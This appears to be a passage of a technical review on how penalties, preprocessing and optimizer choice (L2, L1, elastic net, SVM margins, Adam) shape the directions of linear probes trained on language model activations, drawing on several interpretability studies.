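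For a fixed C in scikit-learn, the strength of the L2 penalty, λ, also depends on the number of examples. C multiplies the summed loss, so λ = 1/(nC) when the loss is averaged over n examples. The default C = 1 gives λ = 0.005 for 200 examples and 0.00005 for 20,000.

Preprocessing changes the penalty in less obvious ways. If a researcher replaces each activation x with Ax and then fits an L2 probe, the penalty on the weights w in the original units is ‖A⁻ᵀw‖² instead of ‖w‖². Three kinds of preprocessing are common.

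*Length normalization* divides each activation by its own length. Von Rütte and colleagues used it because it slightly improved accuracy. For activations with lengths around 50, it makes the same λ about 2,500 times as strong, which moves the probe towards the mean difference.

*Standardizing* divides each entry by its standard deviation. Suppose two neurons vary independently with standard deviations 1 and 10, and the mean difference is (1, 10). With a strong penalty, a probe on the raw activations points along (1, 10), mostly weighting the second neuron. After standardizing, the mean difference is (1, 1), and the strongly penalized probe points along (1, 0.1) in the original units, mostly weighting the first neuron. The cosine between the two probes is 0.20. Standardizing also means that rotating the activations beforehand can change the result, because it rescales along the neuron axes.

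*Whitening* multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which gives them the same variance in every direction and removes correlations. In the new units, the ridge solution is proportional to Σ^(−1/2)δ for every λ. Converting it back gives Σ⁻¹δ, which is Fisher's discriminant, so λ no longer affects the direction. Whitening requires Σ to have an inverse, and an estimate of Σ from 200 sentences in 4,096 dimensions has none. The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which brings back the choice of λ. Even when the inverse exists, whitening multiplies by the inverses of small singular values, which *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) lists as a source of numerical instability.

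*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes the same problem in terms of which coordinate changes leave a method consistent. Computing a mean difference requires no notion of length. If the activations become Ax, the mean difference becomes Aδ, which still connects the same two class averages. Probe weights instead transform by A⁻ᵀ. An L2 penalty gives consistent results only under changes that preserve length, such as rotations. Using a mean difference as a probe also involves a choice of units, because it treats a displacement between activations as a list of weights. That is why the standardized and raw probes in the example above disagree.

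### The causal inner product

One might hope that the model itself determines the right units. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that its training doesn't. A language model computes the probability of the next word y from its final activation h and a stored vector γ(y) for each word, called the word's *unembedding vector*:

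P(y) ∝ exp(h·γ(y)).

Replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every h with A⁻ᵀh, where A is any invertible matrix, leaves the dot products and therefore all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on h and γ only through these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer either version, although their lengths and angles differ. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about whitening the residual stream, which leaves the predictions unchanged if the unembedding vectors change to match.

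One limit of this argument is that a trained model has a particular set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about those weights. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* accepts this, but replies that more general claims require showing that the geometry is stable across training runs. Many models also divide each activation by its root-mean-square entry before a layer uses it. This value is proportional to the activation's Euclidean length, so length does matter within the network. The argument is therefore strongest after the last such step, which is where Park and colleagues apply it. It is also strong for the query and key vectors inside attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. In ordinary dot-product attention, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose does not change what the model computes, but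 it can change an L2 probe fitted to the keys.

To choose among the possible geometries, Park and colleagues add a principle: concepts that can vary independently, such as English versus French and male versus female, should be perpendicular. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This still leaves one free number per dimension, for which they have no principle. Setting all of these to 1 gives the *causal inner product*,

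⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. It is the ordinary dot product after whitening those vectors.

A probe on the final activation h takes dot products with h, as the unembedding vectors γ do, so the causal inner product can also measure the length of the probe's weights w. Penalizing that length replaces ‖w‖₂² with wᵀCov(γ)⁻¹w. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with covariance proportional to Cov(γ), which assumes that a concept's probe weights are distributed like the model's unembedding vectors. This assumption is more specific about the model than the Euclidean prior's, and might be better. The argument covers only the final layer, since Park and colleagues leave intermediate layers, where most probing happens, to future work.

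"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests an inner product based on the inverse covariance of the word vectors, using 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular under this inner product, but those for related concepts, such as pairs of languages, were not. The paper also uses the inverse covariance to turn differences between word vectors into steering vectors. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word.

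*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicularity is not evidence for the geometry. Whitening pushes the word vectors towards being perpendicular whatever they mean, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway (in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two of them is typically about 0.016). After whitening, words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness direction, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. The same geometry that real categories had also appeared in categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", and in an untrained unembedding matrix.

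The criticism invalidates the perpendicularity test but doesn't show that Euclidean length is better. The steering results don't depend on that test, and there is some other evidence for whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on unembedding vectors without whitening learned no meaningful features, though it gives examples rather than a score. Researchers still disagree in practice. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the causal inner product to study how languages affect each other inside a model, while *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) treats the geometry as a choice and tries both options.

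### How much the setting matters in practice

Accuracy often hardly depends on the L2 strength λ. For example, Yi, Bruno and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Understanding of English Verb Classes and Alternations*, trained probes on BERT to predict whether a verb fits a sentence pattern such as "sprayed the wall with paint". Accuracy stayed between 98.3% and 99.1% as they varied λ from 0.01 to 1 and, separately, limited the number of dimensions. But cutting the training data to a tenth lowered the linear probe's accuracy from 98.8% to 86.9%.

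Yi and colleagues didn't compare directions, and this doesn't show that the direction was stable. Each of their probes had about 257 training verbs and 768 dimensions, so by Cover's counting argument the data could not determine the direction. The penalty can change the direction a lot while barely changing accuracy. Suppose two entries vary independently with variances 1 and 0.0001, and the mean difference is (3, 0.01). The ridge solution is proportional to (3, 100) at λ = 0 and to (3, 1) at λ = 0.01. With normally distributed classes, accuracy falls only from 94.3% to 93.3%, but the direction turns by 70° (a cosine of 0.34 between the two probes).

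A low cosine can therefore exaggerate the difference between two probes as detectors. Ying and colleagues propose a version that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it, the *Mahalanobis cosine*:

uᵀΣₜv / √(uᵀΣₜu · vᵀΣₜv),

where Σₜ is the covariance of all the activations, both classes together. For the two probes above it is 0.98. To test the measure, they trained probes on one dataset and checked how well each of them ranked the examples in another. On truthfulness datasets in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the Mahalanobis cosine with a probe trained on the second dataset accounted for 98% of the variance in performance, compared with 44% for the ordinary cosine. On general language benchmarks the figures were 94% and 6%. They compared probes from different datasets, not different penalties, but the reason is the same: a change along a direction in which the data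 hardly vary has little effect on the scores. It can still matter to someone who wants to know which neurons the probe uses, or who adds the vector to an activation.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives partial evidence about the direction itself. It compares logistic regression with the mean difference, which is the strong-penalty end of the regularization path. For compassion, the two directions were almost the same, with an average cosine across layers of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80. The lowest value, which corresponds to an angle of 37°, came from the case where the classes were hardest to separate. Either a strong penalty or activations that vary about equally in the relevant directions would produce high cosines, so the cosines alone don't show the cause.

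Some researchers choose λ by its effect on prediction. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) state their L2 penalty and tune its strength on held-out sentences. They trained on up to 80,000 sentences, with at most 4,096 entries per layer, so their data constrain the direction far more than 257 verbs do. Tuning suits their main claim that a probe trained on artificially corrupted sentences also detects real grammatical errors.

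The most direct way to measure how much λ changes a probe's direction is to fit probes to the same activations with different λ and compute the ordinary and Mahalanobis cosines between them. Published values seem to be rare, although computing them requires only refitting the probe a few times.

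## L1 penalties on probes and the search for single neurons

An L1 penalty sets most of a probe's weights to exactly zero, leaving a short list of neurons with nonzero weights. (Most probing studies call every coordinate of an activation a neuron, including coordinates of the residual stream.) The list can show where the model stores the concept only if the individual axes of activation space are meaningful, and even then it can leave out neurons that carry the concept.

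### Why L1 gives exact zeros

In two dimensions, the weights with ‖w‖₁ ≤ t form a diamond with corners on the axes, and those with ‖w‖₂ ≤ t form a disc. Fitting a probe under either limit means finding the point in the region with the lowest loss. If the limit has any effect, that point is on the boundary, and no small move within the region lowers the loss. On the circle, the loss must therefore fall fastest straight outwards, so each boundary point is the solution for only one direction of steepest descent. At the diamond's corner (t, 0), that direction can be anywhere within 45° of the positive first axis. Many different datasets therefore lead to the same corner, where the second weight is exactly zero. In more dimensions, the diamond also has edges and faces on which only some weights are non-zero.

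The penalty form gives the same result. An L1 penalty adds λ to the objective per unit of weight, however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless moving it reduces the loss by more than λ per unit. A squared L2 penalty adds almost nothing per unit near zero, so almost any reduction in loss moves the weight off zero. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) gives both solutions for least squares with uncorrelated inputs of equal scale. L1 moves each unpenalized weight towards zero by λ/2 and stops at zero, while L2 divides it by 1 + λ. Weights of 3 and 0.8 become 2 and 0 under L1 with λ = 2, and 1.5 and 0.4 under L2 with λ = 1.

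In the linear approximation behind the strong-penalty limit, the loss of a logistic probe with classes of equal size falls by |δᵢ|/4 per unit of weight on neuron i, where δ is the difference between the class means. As λ decreases from a high value, L1 therefore first gives a non-zero weight to the neuron whose mean activation differs most between the classes. As with L2, the result depends on how each neuron's activations are scaled.

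### Rotating the activations

Suppose a concept is the sum of three neurons out of 4,096, and we apply the same random rotation to every activation vector. The rotated activations contain the same information, and the weights of an L2 probe trained on them rotate in the same way.

The rotation makes the L1 penalty on the same probe about 30 times larger. Before the rotation, the concept direction, scaled to length one, has three non-zero entries of 0.58 and an L1 norm of 1.7. Afterwards it has 4,096 non-zero entries with a typical size of 1/64, and its L1 norm is about 51. Even if we keep only the largest entries, we need about 500 of them to reach a cosine of 0.71 with the full direction, and about 1,800 to reach 0.95.

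An L1 probe refitted to the rotated data might still return a short list, because it can use a different direction that fits the training labels. Zou and Hastie note that the lasso can't select more inputs than there are examples. An L1 probe trained on 200 sentences therefore selects at most 200 neurons, whether or not the activations are rotated. A short list is weak evidence that a concept lies along the axes, unless the same procedure on rotated activations gives a longer list or a less accurate probe.

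### How many examples each penalty needs

L1 has a large advantage when only a few neurons matter. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, considered logistic regression with n inputs, of which r are enough to predict the label well. If the L1 limit is chosen on held-out data, the number of training examples sufficient to nearly match the best predictor that uses r inputs grows only logarithmically with n, and at most polynomially with r and the size of the weights.

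Ng also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm whose predictions stay the same when all the input vectors are rotated together, such as L2 logistic regression and support vector machines. For each such algorithm, there is a problem where a threshold on a single input determines the label, yet the number of examples needed to reach a small error rate ε grows at least in proportion to n/ε. The reason is easiest to see when the input vectors are spread equally in all directions. The algorithm then does exactly as well when the label depends on the first axis as when it depends on any other direction, so it needs as many examples to find that axis as to find an arbitrary direction in n dimensions. Going from 100 inputs to 4,096 multiplies n by 41 but log n by only 1.8.

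In simulations with 100 examples and one relevant input, the error of L1 logistic regression stayed low even with 1,000 inputs. The error of L2 logistic regression rapidly approached 50%, which is chance.

The theorem doesn't imply that L1 is better for language models. The lower bound is a worst case, and Ng points out that support vector machines can work well in very many dimensions if the margin is wide relative to the spread of the data. L1's advantage also depends on r being small, and for a concept that lies along an arbitrary direction, r is close to n. So if an L1 probe predicts held-out labels better than a well-tuned L2 probe when examples are scarce, that is some evidence that a few neurons are enough to predict the concept.

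### Correlated neurons

The neurons that an L1-penalized probe selects may be enough to predict a concept without being the only ones that carry it. If two neurons always have equal values, an L2 penalty gives them equal weights, while an L1 penalty does not determine how the weight is split between them. If the second neuron's values are always 5% larger, the L1 penalty puts all the weight on that neuron. When two neurons are very similar but not identical, small chance differences in the sample can determine which one the probe selects.

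Zou and Hastie's *elastic net* uses both penalties, λ₁‖w‖₁ + λ₂‖w‖₂². The L1 part produces zeros, while the L2 part favors sharing weight among similar inputs. For standardized inputs with correlation ρ, they show that two weights of the same sign can differ by at most √(2(1−ρ))/λ₂ times the size of the label vector. With λ₂ = 1, this factor is 1 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, so highly correlated inputs tend to enter or leave the list of selected inputs together.

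In one of their simulations, 15 of 40 inputs affected the outcome, in three groups of five near-copies. The lasso kept a median of 11 inputs. The elastic net kept a median of 16, and its prediction error was about a quarter lower. In another simulation, where 20 of 40 moderately correlated inputs had equal effects, ridge regression predicted better than either.

The number of neurons that an L1-penalized probe selects is a poor estimate of how many neurons carry a concept. If a model stores the concept in 50 nearly identical neurons, the probe may select only one. Setting that neuron to zero would leave the concept almost intact in the other 49.

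### What an L1 probe can support

Wang and colleagues used an L1 penalty to test whether grammaticality is localized. They concatenated the activations from all layers and adjusted the penalty until a chosen share of the probe's weights was non-zero. They then refitted an L2 probe on the selected neurons and compared it with L2 probes on 30 random sets of the same size. At the smallest share, 0.01%, or about ten neurons, the probe on the selected neurons still performed well on a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. Probes on the random sets also picked up some of the signal, but the gap between selected and random neurons was wider for smaller sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across most layers, but that a small subset of neurons carries a disproportionate share.

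The random sets are a useful control because the accuracy of ten neurons would be hard to interpret without them. However, the number ten is a setting of the experiment rather than a measured result. The comparison also favours the selected neurons, since L1 could search tens of thousands of candidates for a good set, while the random sets were drawn without any search. Running the same L1 selection on rotated activations would show how much of the gap comes from the neuron axes and how much from the search.

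Other claims don't depend on which weights are zero. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm from images and instructions. They tested whether the model's activations predict how its embedding of the scene will change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They trained lasso probes and small neural-network probes on activations from four layers and, as a baseline, trained the same kinds of probe on the current embedding.

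The best probes on activations consistently beat the best probes on embeddings. Molinari and colleagues also ran a test with shuffled labels, and all 123 probes with any predictive power passed it. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about coming changes, and that this information is easier to extract from them than from the embeddings. The L1 penalty here mainly protects against overfitting, so an L2 probe with similar accuracy would support the same conclusion.

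The results don't show which neurons hold the information or whether the model uses it. Molinari and colleagues interpret them as a sign of an internal world model, but activations that encode the arm's next movement would also help predict how the scene changes.

### Comparing neuron rankings

Researchers have used L1, L2 and elastic net penalties to search for important neurons. Fan and colleagues trace the use of L1 to Radford and colleagues, who wanted a few specialized neurons, and the use of L2 to Lakretz and colleagues. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues used the elastic net to find both specialized neurons and groups of correlated neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard limit of k neurons per probe, and set k to 1 to look for neurons devoted to one concept.

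Fan and colleagues, whose accuracy figures for BERT appear above, also measured how much the methods agree on which neurons rank highest. They studied three language models with 768 neurons per layer, and concepts such as parts of speech and types of phrase. For each concept, they ranked the neurons of a layer with six methods: L1, L2 and elastic-net probes, the mean difference, a Gaussian classifier, and a measure of how often a neuron is highly active on words with the concept. They then compared the top 10 to 50 neurons from each ranking.

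| Rankings compared (BERT, parts of speech) | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Mean difference and elastic net | up to 66% |
| L1 and elastic net | up to 64% |
| Mean difference and L1 | up to 55% |
| L2 and any other method | at most 29% |
| Random neurons and any method | under 3% |

Fan and colleagues regard agreement between such different methods as a sign that the neurons matter, but the methods are less independent than they look. The elastic net contains an L1 penalty. As λ falls from a high value, the first neuron that an L1 probe selects is the one with the largest mean difference, so the L1 and mean-difference rankings partly agree by construction. The L2 ranking overlaps little with the others, as one would expect if many neurons carry similar information, since L2 spreads weight across them.

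In the last layers of the other two models, RoBERTa and XLM-R, the L2 ranking agreed better with the consensus of all the methods (0.51 and 0.46) than the L1 ranking did (0.35 and 0.27). Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in those layers are highly correlated. If so, a researcher who used only L1 would find specialized neurons in layers where the information is especially redundant. In BERT, even 30 random neurons predicted parts of speech with 81% accuracy.

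### Whether the axes are special

All of this matters less if neurons are natural units of the model. They plausibly are inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, which have a privileged basis. This is less clear for the residual stream, which *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes as having no rotational preference before training, though training could create one. Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, scales each parameter's update separately, so its behaviour depends on the axes. *S2D* (2026) cites earlier findings that this scaling favours the axes used in training and contributes to outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with extreme values. When researchers rotated those axes during training, the outliers disappeared and performance didn't suffer. An axis can therefore stand out because of the optimizer without representing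 anything the model needs.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether the axes are arbitrary, in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They compared 12 language models from six families on 627 sentences. For each neuron in one model, they found the most correlated neuron in another, then measured the pair's correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after rotating one model's activations, which preserves all distances between activations but changes the axes. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation would not change the correlations.

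The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that appeared in all 12 pairs of models. Rotation also lowered the models' alignment with brain recordings of people reading the same sentences, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Alignment with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone fell too. But in nearly every comparison, some other rotation did better than the original axes, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical".

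That is evidence against treating the axes as arbitrary, but weak support for an L1 prior. A drop of 0.02 means random directions match other models' neurons nearly as well as real neurons do. Because this figure is an average, a few neurons could still align closely with particular concepts, and an L1 probe might identify those correctly.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives evidence that models don't need any particular axes. Oskin trained small 12-layer transformers with a fixed rotation inserted partway through the residual stream. Across 25 runs, 13 different rotations produced models of the same quality. Oskin also compared two ordinary models trained from different random seeds, after aligning the directions they use to predict words. Their concept directions were about 90° apart, as expected for unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space.

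These results are compatible with those of de Varda and colleagues. A model can work equally well with many sets of axes and still, once trained, have slightly more meaningful responses along its own axes. But if the directions that hold concepts differ between training runs, a list of neuron numbers from an L1 probe on one trained model shouldn't be expected to carry over to another.

### SAE latents as axes

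An L1 penalty should suit SAE latents better than neurons. The latent space has natural axes, because the encoder's non-linear function acts on each latent separately, and training favours having few latents active at once. If some latents correspond closely to a concept, a probe with a few non-zero weights should be enough to detect the concept. By Ng's theorem, this probe should also need far fewer training examples than an L2 probe on the activations.

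Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including identifying front-page headlines and detecting spam. Their main experiments used Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the classes and trained an L1 logistic probe on them. The baselines, which used the model's raw activations, were L2 logistic regression, unpenalized logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

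To avoid choosing methods by their test scores, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to select the best method for each task, with and without SAE probes among the candidates, and compared the test scores of the two selections. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. They then varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples and, separately, made one class rare. Including SAE probes did not improve the average score in either case, although they were sometimes selected for as many as 40 tasks. In direct comparisons with L2 logistic regression, SAE probes also gave no advantage when training data were mislabelled, and they often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

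The result with few examples is the most informative, because a correct sparse prior should help most when data is scarce. One explanation is that latents are often narrower than the concepts people care about. At detecting the phrase "living room", one latent scored 0.99 on English test prompts (0.5 is chance) but 0.64 on French ones, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Probes also did better on average when they used more latents and when the SAE had more latents active per token, the opposite of what we would expect if a few latents captured each concept.

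The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the L1 penalty. The SAE probes differ from the L2 baseline in their inputs, selection step and norm, and choosing 16 latents out of a million imposes far more sparsity than the L1 penalty that follows. An L2 probe on the same latents and an L1 probe on the raw activations would help separate these effects. Kantamneni and colleagues also caution that even a model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage as inputs to a probe.

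Two earlier studies had been more favourable to SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to weak baselines. Their SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token of each prompt. Taking each latent's maximum over all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, but letting the baselines use all the tokens too brought it down to 8.7%. The probes in one of the favourable studies, by Gallifant and colleagues (2025), used every latent in the SAE, so their success isn't evidence that a few latents are enough.

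Extreme sparsity did help in one case. A vote among three language models corrected about a quarter of the labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had trained all their classifiers on the original labels. On the sentences with corrected labels, a classifier that used a single latent did better than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on the activations. A classifier with one input has little capacity to learn labelling mistakes. On the whole dataset, with the corrected labels, all three classifiers had about the same accuracy.

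## Margins, and what the optimizer assumes when no penalty is set

Many probes are trained without a penalty. The researcher runs an optimizer on the logistic loss until every training example is on the correct side of the boundary, then uses the resulting direction. That direction still depends on a norm, because as training continues, different optimizers approach solutions that maximize the margin in different norms.

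### The support vector machine

If the lowest correct score of a probe is exactly 1, the L2 distance from its boundary to the nearest example is 1/‖w‖₂. To find the widest margin, one therefore looks for the shortest weights that give every example a score of at least 1:

minimize ‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i.

The *support vector machine*, or SVM, is the classifier that solves this problem. The examples that score exactly 1 are its *support vectors*, and they alone fix the direction. To see why, suppose an example scores 3 and deleting it would allow a shorter w′. A small step from w towards w′ would then shorten w, keep every other score at 1 or more, and leave the deleted example's score close to 3. So a shorter solution would have existed before the deletion, which contradicts the choice of w. The solution is a weighted sum of the support vectors:

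w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 for every example that scores above 1.

The mean difference is also a weighted sum of the examples, but all the examples in a class have the same weight.

### How one sentence can turn the probe

Suppose the first entry of an activation records whether a sentence is true and the second whether it is cheerful. Of 200 training sentences, 99 are true and cheerful, with activation (1, 1), and 100 are false and gloomy, with activation (−1, −1). The remaining sentence is true but gloomy, with activation (1, −1).

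With b = 0, the first 199 sentences all give the constraint w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the last gives w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), which measures only truth. If an annotator mislabels the last sentence as false, its constraint becomes w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1 and the shortest solution turns by 90° to (0, 1), which measures only cheerfulness. In both cases, α is ½ for the last sentence, and the α values for the other 199 sum to ½.

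The mean difference is 44.7° from the first axis with the correct label and 45.3° with the wrong one. The wrong label barely changes its direction, but even when all the labels are correct, it mixes truth and cheerfulness almost equally.

Maximizing the margin assumes that borderline cases are more informative about a concept than typical ones. This is reasonable when the labels are reliable and the borderline cases separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. It is risky for a dataset like the grammaticality one that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, where about a quarter of the labels seemed to be wrong.

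Most SVM software solves a softer version of the problem. It replaces the hard requirements with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), summed over the examples and multiplied by a number C, which is also the upper limit on every αᵢ. With C = 0.01, the probe in the example is (0.51, 0.49) with the correct label and (0.49, 0.51) with the wrong one, so it behaves much like the mean difference. With the common default, C = 1, the probe in this example is the same as under the hard requirements.

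A two-dimensional example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because in thousands of dimensions each activation also has a component that it shares with almost no other. As a simple model, suppose each of 200 activations has a coordinate of +1 or −1 on a concept axis, depending on its class, and a component of length r along a dimension of its own. The table gives the angle between the concept axis and a probe without an offset.

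| r | Either method, no errors | Maximum margin, one wrong label | Mean difference, one wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4° | 64° | 4° |
| 10 | 35° | 38° | 36° |

When every label is correct, the two methods give the same direction, because every example is a support vector with the same α. To fit a wrong label, the probe needs extra weight on the mislabelled sentence's own dimension. When r = 1, this weight is large, and the mislabelled sentence has 133 times the α of a correctly labelled one. When r = 10, a small weight is enough, and the ratio is about 5. Accuracy on new sentences doesn't reveal the problem in either case, because they don't vary along the mislabelled sentence's dimension. Even the probe at 64° classifies all of them correctly.

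Some results on real activations are consistent with this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that unpenalized logistic probes and mean differences were nearly identical with 10 training examples but clearly different with 50. As they increased the training set from 10 to 250 images per class, the logistic probes kept getting more accurate and the mean differences did not. They attribute this to averaging, which limits the influence of a single counterexample, whereas a classifier can move its boundary to fit it. Fitting unusual examples more closely therefore seems to have helped with detecting objects in images.

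### Gradient descent without a penalty

A researcher who uses no penalty or margin objective can still end up with the SVM direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for logistic regression without an offset, trained by gradient descent on separable data.

1. *The weights grow without limit.* Each step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of every yᵢxᵢ to w. Since no finite w minimizes the logistic loss on separable data, training never comes to rest, and all the scores go to infinity.
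2. *The lowest scores take over.* For large scores, the multiple of yᵢxᵢ in each step is proportional to exp(−score). As the weights get longer, the lowest-scoring examples therefore dominate the steps, just as they dominate the loss when a penalty vanishes.
3. *The direction becomes that of the SVM.* After enough steps, w is almost entirely a positive combination of the examples nearest the boundary. That is the condition that identifies the SVM solution.
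4. *The length grows logarithmically.* If the lowest scores after t steps are about log t, then exp(−score) is about 1/t, and adding up steps of size 1/t gives log t again.

The result is

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. Dividing by the length shows that the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the loss about a thousand times smaller but only halves the error in the direction.

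The limit doesn't depend on the starting point, or on the step size as long as it is small enough. It is also the direction that an L2-penalized probe approaches as the penalty goes to zero. In experiments, Soudry and colleagues saw the same limit when they added momentum or used random subsets of the data. So on separable data, training a probe by gradient descent "without regularization" amounts to choosing the L2 margin.

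If the software treats the offset b as one more weight, on an input that always equals 1, gradient descent in the limit minimizes ‖w‖₂² + b² instead of ‖w‖₂². The two solutions can differ noticeably when all the activations lie far from the origin, because b then has to be large.

None of this applies when the classes overlap and the activations span the space, because every optimizer that converges then finds the same probe.

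### Adam

Researchers who write their own probe code often use Adam. For each weight it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it changes the weight by

−η · m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small *stability constant*, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, m/√v is close to +1 or −1. All the weights then move at nearly the same speed, however large or small their gradients are. Gradient descent moves a weight ten times as fast if its gradient is ten times as large.

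Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved what this does to a linear probe. They set ε to zero, used the whole dataset at every step and let the learning rate decay. Under these conditions Adam approaches the maximum *max-norm margin*, which is the largest possible value of the lowest score divided by the largest absolute weight. (The name refers to the norm of the weights. As a distance from the boundary to the nearest example, this margin is measured in the L1 norm.)

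As in the one-point example, this norm favours weights of equal size, and the effect is stronger in high dimensions. Finding the maximum max-norm margin is a linear program. Counting its constraints shows that with n examples and d weights, a unique solution has at least d − n + 1 weights tied for the largest absolute value. With 200 example sentences and 4,096 weights, at least 3,897 of the weights in such a solution have the same size and differ at most in sign.

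Adam is therefore biased towards probes that use almost every neuron as some evidence for the concept. This bias, like that of an L1 penalty, depends on the neuron axes. It also makes the weights nearly useless for ranking neurons. Even if only twelve neurons encoded the concept, a probe trained to this limit would still have weights of the maximum size on thousands of others.

Adam can also approach its limit much faster than gradient descent. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the bound that Zhang and colleagues prove on the distance from the best margin falls as t^(−1/4), compared with 1/log t for gradient descent. They tested the theory on 50 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels. After a million steps, Adam had reached the max-norm margin with both ε = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and gradient descent had reached the L2 margin. They chose this dataset from ten because its max-norm and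 L2 solutions differed most, so the experiment doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

**Weight decay.** Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent this is the same as a squared L2 penalty, but in AdamW, the most common version of Adam with weight decay, it isn't, so switching it on doesn't restore the L2 preference. The decay pulls a weight back by λ|w| and the gradient term pushes it by about 1 at most, so no weight can settle at a magnitude above 1/λ. Xie and Li proved in 2024, as Zhang and colleagues note, that if AdamW converges, it converges to a solution of a problem with a limit on the max-norm.

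**The stability constant.** A 2022 theorem shows that Adam with any fixed positive ε ends at the L2 margin, which seems to contradict all this. As the loss goes to zero, so do the gradients. Eventually √v is much smaller than ε, the denominator is practically constant, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) works out when this happens. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the time until the updates resemble gradient descent grows only with the square of log(1/ε), so lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ makes it about four times as long. The time to come within a set distance of the best L2 margin is much longer, because it grows as a power of 1/ε.

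The delay arises because the weight vector is already long when the updates start to become gradient-like. Its length is then proportional to log(1/ε), and turning a long vector takes about as much movement as its length. After that, the total distance the weights move grows only logarithmically, as it does in gradient descent. In experiments with 64 examples in 128 dimensions, at the smallest ε tested, 83% of the gap between the max-norm solution and the best L2 margin remained when the updates became strongly gradient-like. For a probe trained for an ordinary length of time with a small ε, the max-norm result is more relevant.

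**Batch size.** Processing one example at a time can change Adam's limit, as Baek, Song and Yun (2025) showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data*. With the full dataset, Adam squares the average gradient, so the numerator and denominator nearly cancel and leave only a sign. With single examples it averages the squares of separate gradients, and the cancellation is incomplete. The result then depends on the data:

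- For the examples (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), Adam reached the L2 margin. The entries within each example all have the same size, so v is the same for every weight, and dividing by √v doesn't change the direction of the update.
- For four examples that each had one large entry, on a different axis each time, and 0.1 everywhere else, it reached the max-norm margin.
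- For ten random points in 50 dimensions it reached neither, though it ended closer to the L2 solution than full-batch Adam did.

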